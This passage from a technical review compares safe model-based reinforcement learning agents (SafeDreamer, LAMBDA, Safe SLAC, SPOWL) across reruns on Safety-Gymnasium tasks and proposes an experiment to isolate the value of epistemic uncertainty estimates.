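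The lower budget is a more serious problem because most of the other baseline settings stayed the same. A LAMBDA agent with a cost of 20 meets the original budget of 25 but is ten times over the rerun's budget of 2. Its Lagrange multiplier has to rise further than before to bring the cost down to 2, and the listed settings make that slow. LAMBDA's penalty coefficient $\mu$ starts at $5\times10^{-9}$. If it grows by a factor of $1+10^{-5}$ per update, a constant excess of 10 raises the multiplier to only about 0.03 over the 200,000 updates of a 2-million-step run. In BSRP-Lag, the same excess raises the multiplier by 10 in a single update. LAMBDA met the budget of 25 with these settings, so a small multiplier can be enough for that limit, but it may not be enough for a budget of 2.

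The two agents may not even have had the same effective budget. BSRP-Lag's summed cost estimates in effect limit it to a cost of about 0.1 per episode. The formula in the LAMBDA paper averages the estimates instead, so with LAMBDA's cost discount a budget of 2 permits a steady cost of about 2.5 per episode. If both agents met these limits exactly, BSRP-Lag's cost would be 96% lower with equally good world models. (LAMBDA's pseudocode adds up the estimates, like BSRP-Lag. If the code does the same, this difference mostly disappears.)

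The Safe SLAC rerun may also differ from the original agent in its multiplier learning rate. The Safe SLAC paper gives two conflicting values, and the rerun used the higher one, $2\times10^{-4}$. Huang and colleagues also lengthened the training sequences from 10 to 15 steps, which might improve the agent's memory of hazards that have left its view.

The newer world model could explain much of the remaining difference. Huang and colleagues attribute LAMBDA's limits partly to the first Dreamer, which lacks DreamerV3's methods for handling signals of very different sizes. If they are right, the rerun reflects progress in world models at least as much as progress in safety. The rerun also shows that an agent without any estimate of epistemic uncertainty can finish training with a very low cost and a competitive reward.

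### Do other reruns agree?

Three later papers reran at least one of the agents.

| Rerun | Setting | Result | Shared authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PIGDreamer* | Images, budget of 2, 4 million steps | SafeDreamer was safe; LAMBDA exceeded the budget; Safe SLAC did worse | One with SafeDreamer |
| *ActSafe* | Images, budget of 25, 5 million steps | LAMBDA did better than BSRP-Lag on both return and safety | First author of LAMBDA |
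| Latyshev and colleagues | Sensor readings, 5 million steps | SafeDreamer's cost was mostly low, but so was its return | None with SafeDreamer |

The *PIGDreamer* rerun supports the original ranking on safety. LAMBDA was still over budget after 4 million steps, so the shorter runs in the SafeDreamer paper probably don't fully explain its high cost. LAMBDA also failed to learn a useful policy on PointButton1, while Safe SLAC failed on PointPush1 and RacecarGoal1. But the rerun kept the budget of 2 and the action repeat of 4, so it shares most of the original comparison's problems. The ranking reversed in the *ActSafe* experiments, which used LAMBDA's usual budget of 25.

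Latyshev and colleagues compared SafeDreamer with their own agent, SPOWL, which plans in a latent world model that doesn't reconstruct observations. SPOWL receives sensor readings and lidar instead of images.

| Task | SafeDreamer's return and cost | SPOWL's return and cost |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 12.0 and 10.3 | 26.9 and 1.5 |
| PointGoal2 | 5.2 and 0 | 13.7 and 4.8 |
| PointPush1 | 12.5 and 7.3 | 18.7 and 1.8 |
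| PointButton1 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 10.0 and 5.4 |
| CarGoal1 | 6.6 and 0 | 31.3 and 1.0 |

SafeDreamer's cost was close to zero on three of these tasks, but its reward on PointButton1 was also almost zero, so its low cost there means little. Its costs on PointGoal1 and PointPush1 varied so much between runs (±9.5 and ±10.4) that the averages are unreliable. SPOWL earned more reward on every task but exceeded a cost of 2 on PointGoal2 and PointButton1. SafeDreamer would rank higher on those two tasks if staying within a cost budget of 2 were the first priority.

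This rerun may also have put SafeDreamer at a disadvantage. For their own experiments with sensor readings, Huang and colleagues changed the state representation to make it easier for the model to learn. If Latyshev and colleagues used the standard readings, SafeDreamer did not have that advantage. On a task with the four-legged Ant robot, the code could not start collecting data because it requires episodes of more than 16 steps and some ended sooner. This software limit is little evidence about the method itself.

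Cao and colleagues provide some further evidence that SafeDreamer's cost is low, since their fine-tuned version finished at about 1 on image-based tasks. The evidence about its reward and its ranking against LAMBDA is less consistent. All of these reruns appear in papers that propose a competing agent, so their authors had more reason to tune their own method than the baselines. Rerunning the agents is also laborious. Huang and colleagues took the baselines that have no world model from the OmniSafe library, but they ran LAMBDA and Safe SLAC from two separate code repositories.

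A reliable ranking on these tasks might still not carry over to others. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for safe agents that learn from images, criticizes Safety-Gymnasium's vision tasks for making little use of their 3D physics. It argues that they make the robot harder to control, and require more computation, without making the tasks deeper or more realistic.

### Comparisons that keep the world model fixed

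LAMBDA estimates its epistemic uncertainty and SafeDreamer doesn't, but they differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show how much the estimate helps. Experiments that keep the same world model and change only how the agent uses uncertainty provide better evidence.

| Comparison | What changes | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA with averages instead of maxima | The reward and cost estimates together | Doesn't separate optimism from pessimism |
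| *ActSafe* with and without pessimism | The pessimism | Small control problems without images |
| UNISafe with different uncertainty measures | The measure | A filter for a given policy, with no cost budget |
| SPOWL with the average or highest cost estimate | How it combines several cost estimates | Sensor readings, and only one model of the dynamics |

Another complication in the LAMBDA ablation is that the version with averages failed to learn PointButton1. Losing the optimistic reward estimate, which encourages exploration, is a more likely cause than losing the pessimistic cost estimate.

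SPOWL's ablation comes closest to testing pessimism alone. The agent's five cost critics share one encoder and one dynamics model, so their estimates can differ on how dangerous a latent state is but not on where an action leads. Latyshev and colleagues varied how the agent combines the five estimates in two places.

In the critics' training targets, using the highest estimate made the critics overestimate cost and led to worse policies, while using the lowest led to dangerous violations. The average worked best. In the penalty in the policy's objective, the highest estimate generally made the agent safer than the average, but on PointGoal2 and PointPush1 it reduced the reward without improving safety. SPOWL therefore uses the average in both places.

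Taking the maximum does more harm in the targets than in the policy's penalty because the error builds up. Suppose the five critics differ only by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest estimate is then about 0.023 above the average. This adds 0.023 once to the policy's penalty, but a one-step target carries the error into the next target, and with a discount of 0.99 it can grow to 0.023/(1 − 0.99) = 2.3. LAMBDA also trains its cost critic on the highest estimates, so the same effect may have contributed to its low cost on PointGoal2. The build-up should be smaller in LAMBDA because its targets include up to 15 predicted steps.

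### An experiment that would isolate uncertainty

A direct test would train several versions of one image-based agent that differ only in how they treat cost. All versions would have the same ensemble of RSSMs, optimiser, cameras and nominal budget, and would use the average reward estimate.

1. **Average:** the mean cost over the ensemble.
2. **Fixed margin:** the same mean, with a tighter budget.
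3. **Disagreement:** the mean plus a multiple of the disagreement between the models' cost predictions.
4. **Noise:** the mean plus a multiple of the randomness that the models predict.

The disagreement should be computed from many rollouts per model, so that it doesn't include random variation between single rollouts. The researchers would then scale the last three versions to have the same average safety margin. If the third version did no better than the second, any margin would work as well as an uncertainty estimate. If the third did better than the second but not the fourth, the agent would benefit from being more careful in some places than in others, but not specifically from being more careful where its model lacks data.

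The researchers should run each version with several cost budgets and compare returns at equal cost, because a more cautious agent will usually have a lower cost and a lower return. They should also measure the cost rate early in training and after a change in the environment, such as new motor gearing. An uncertainty estimate should help most in these periods, when the models have little relevant data. A comparison of finished agents, like the main one in SafeDreamer's rerun, could miss this benefit.

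The test would need more runs than most of these papers use. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a difference $\Delta$ between two versions with 80% probability takes about $16(\sigma/\Delta)^2$ runs of each, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. If $\sigma$ and $\Delta$ are both 5 units of cost, each version needs 16 runs, so four versions need 64 for one task and one budget. LAMBDA takes 13 hours and 20 minutes per million steps. At that speed, 64 runs of a million steps each would take about 850 hours on one machine, and training five RSSMs instead of one would take considerably longer.
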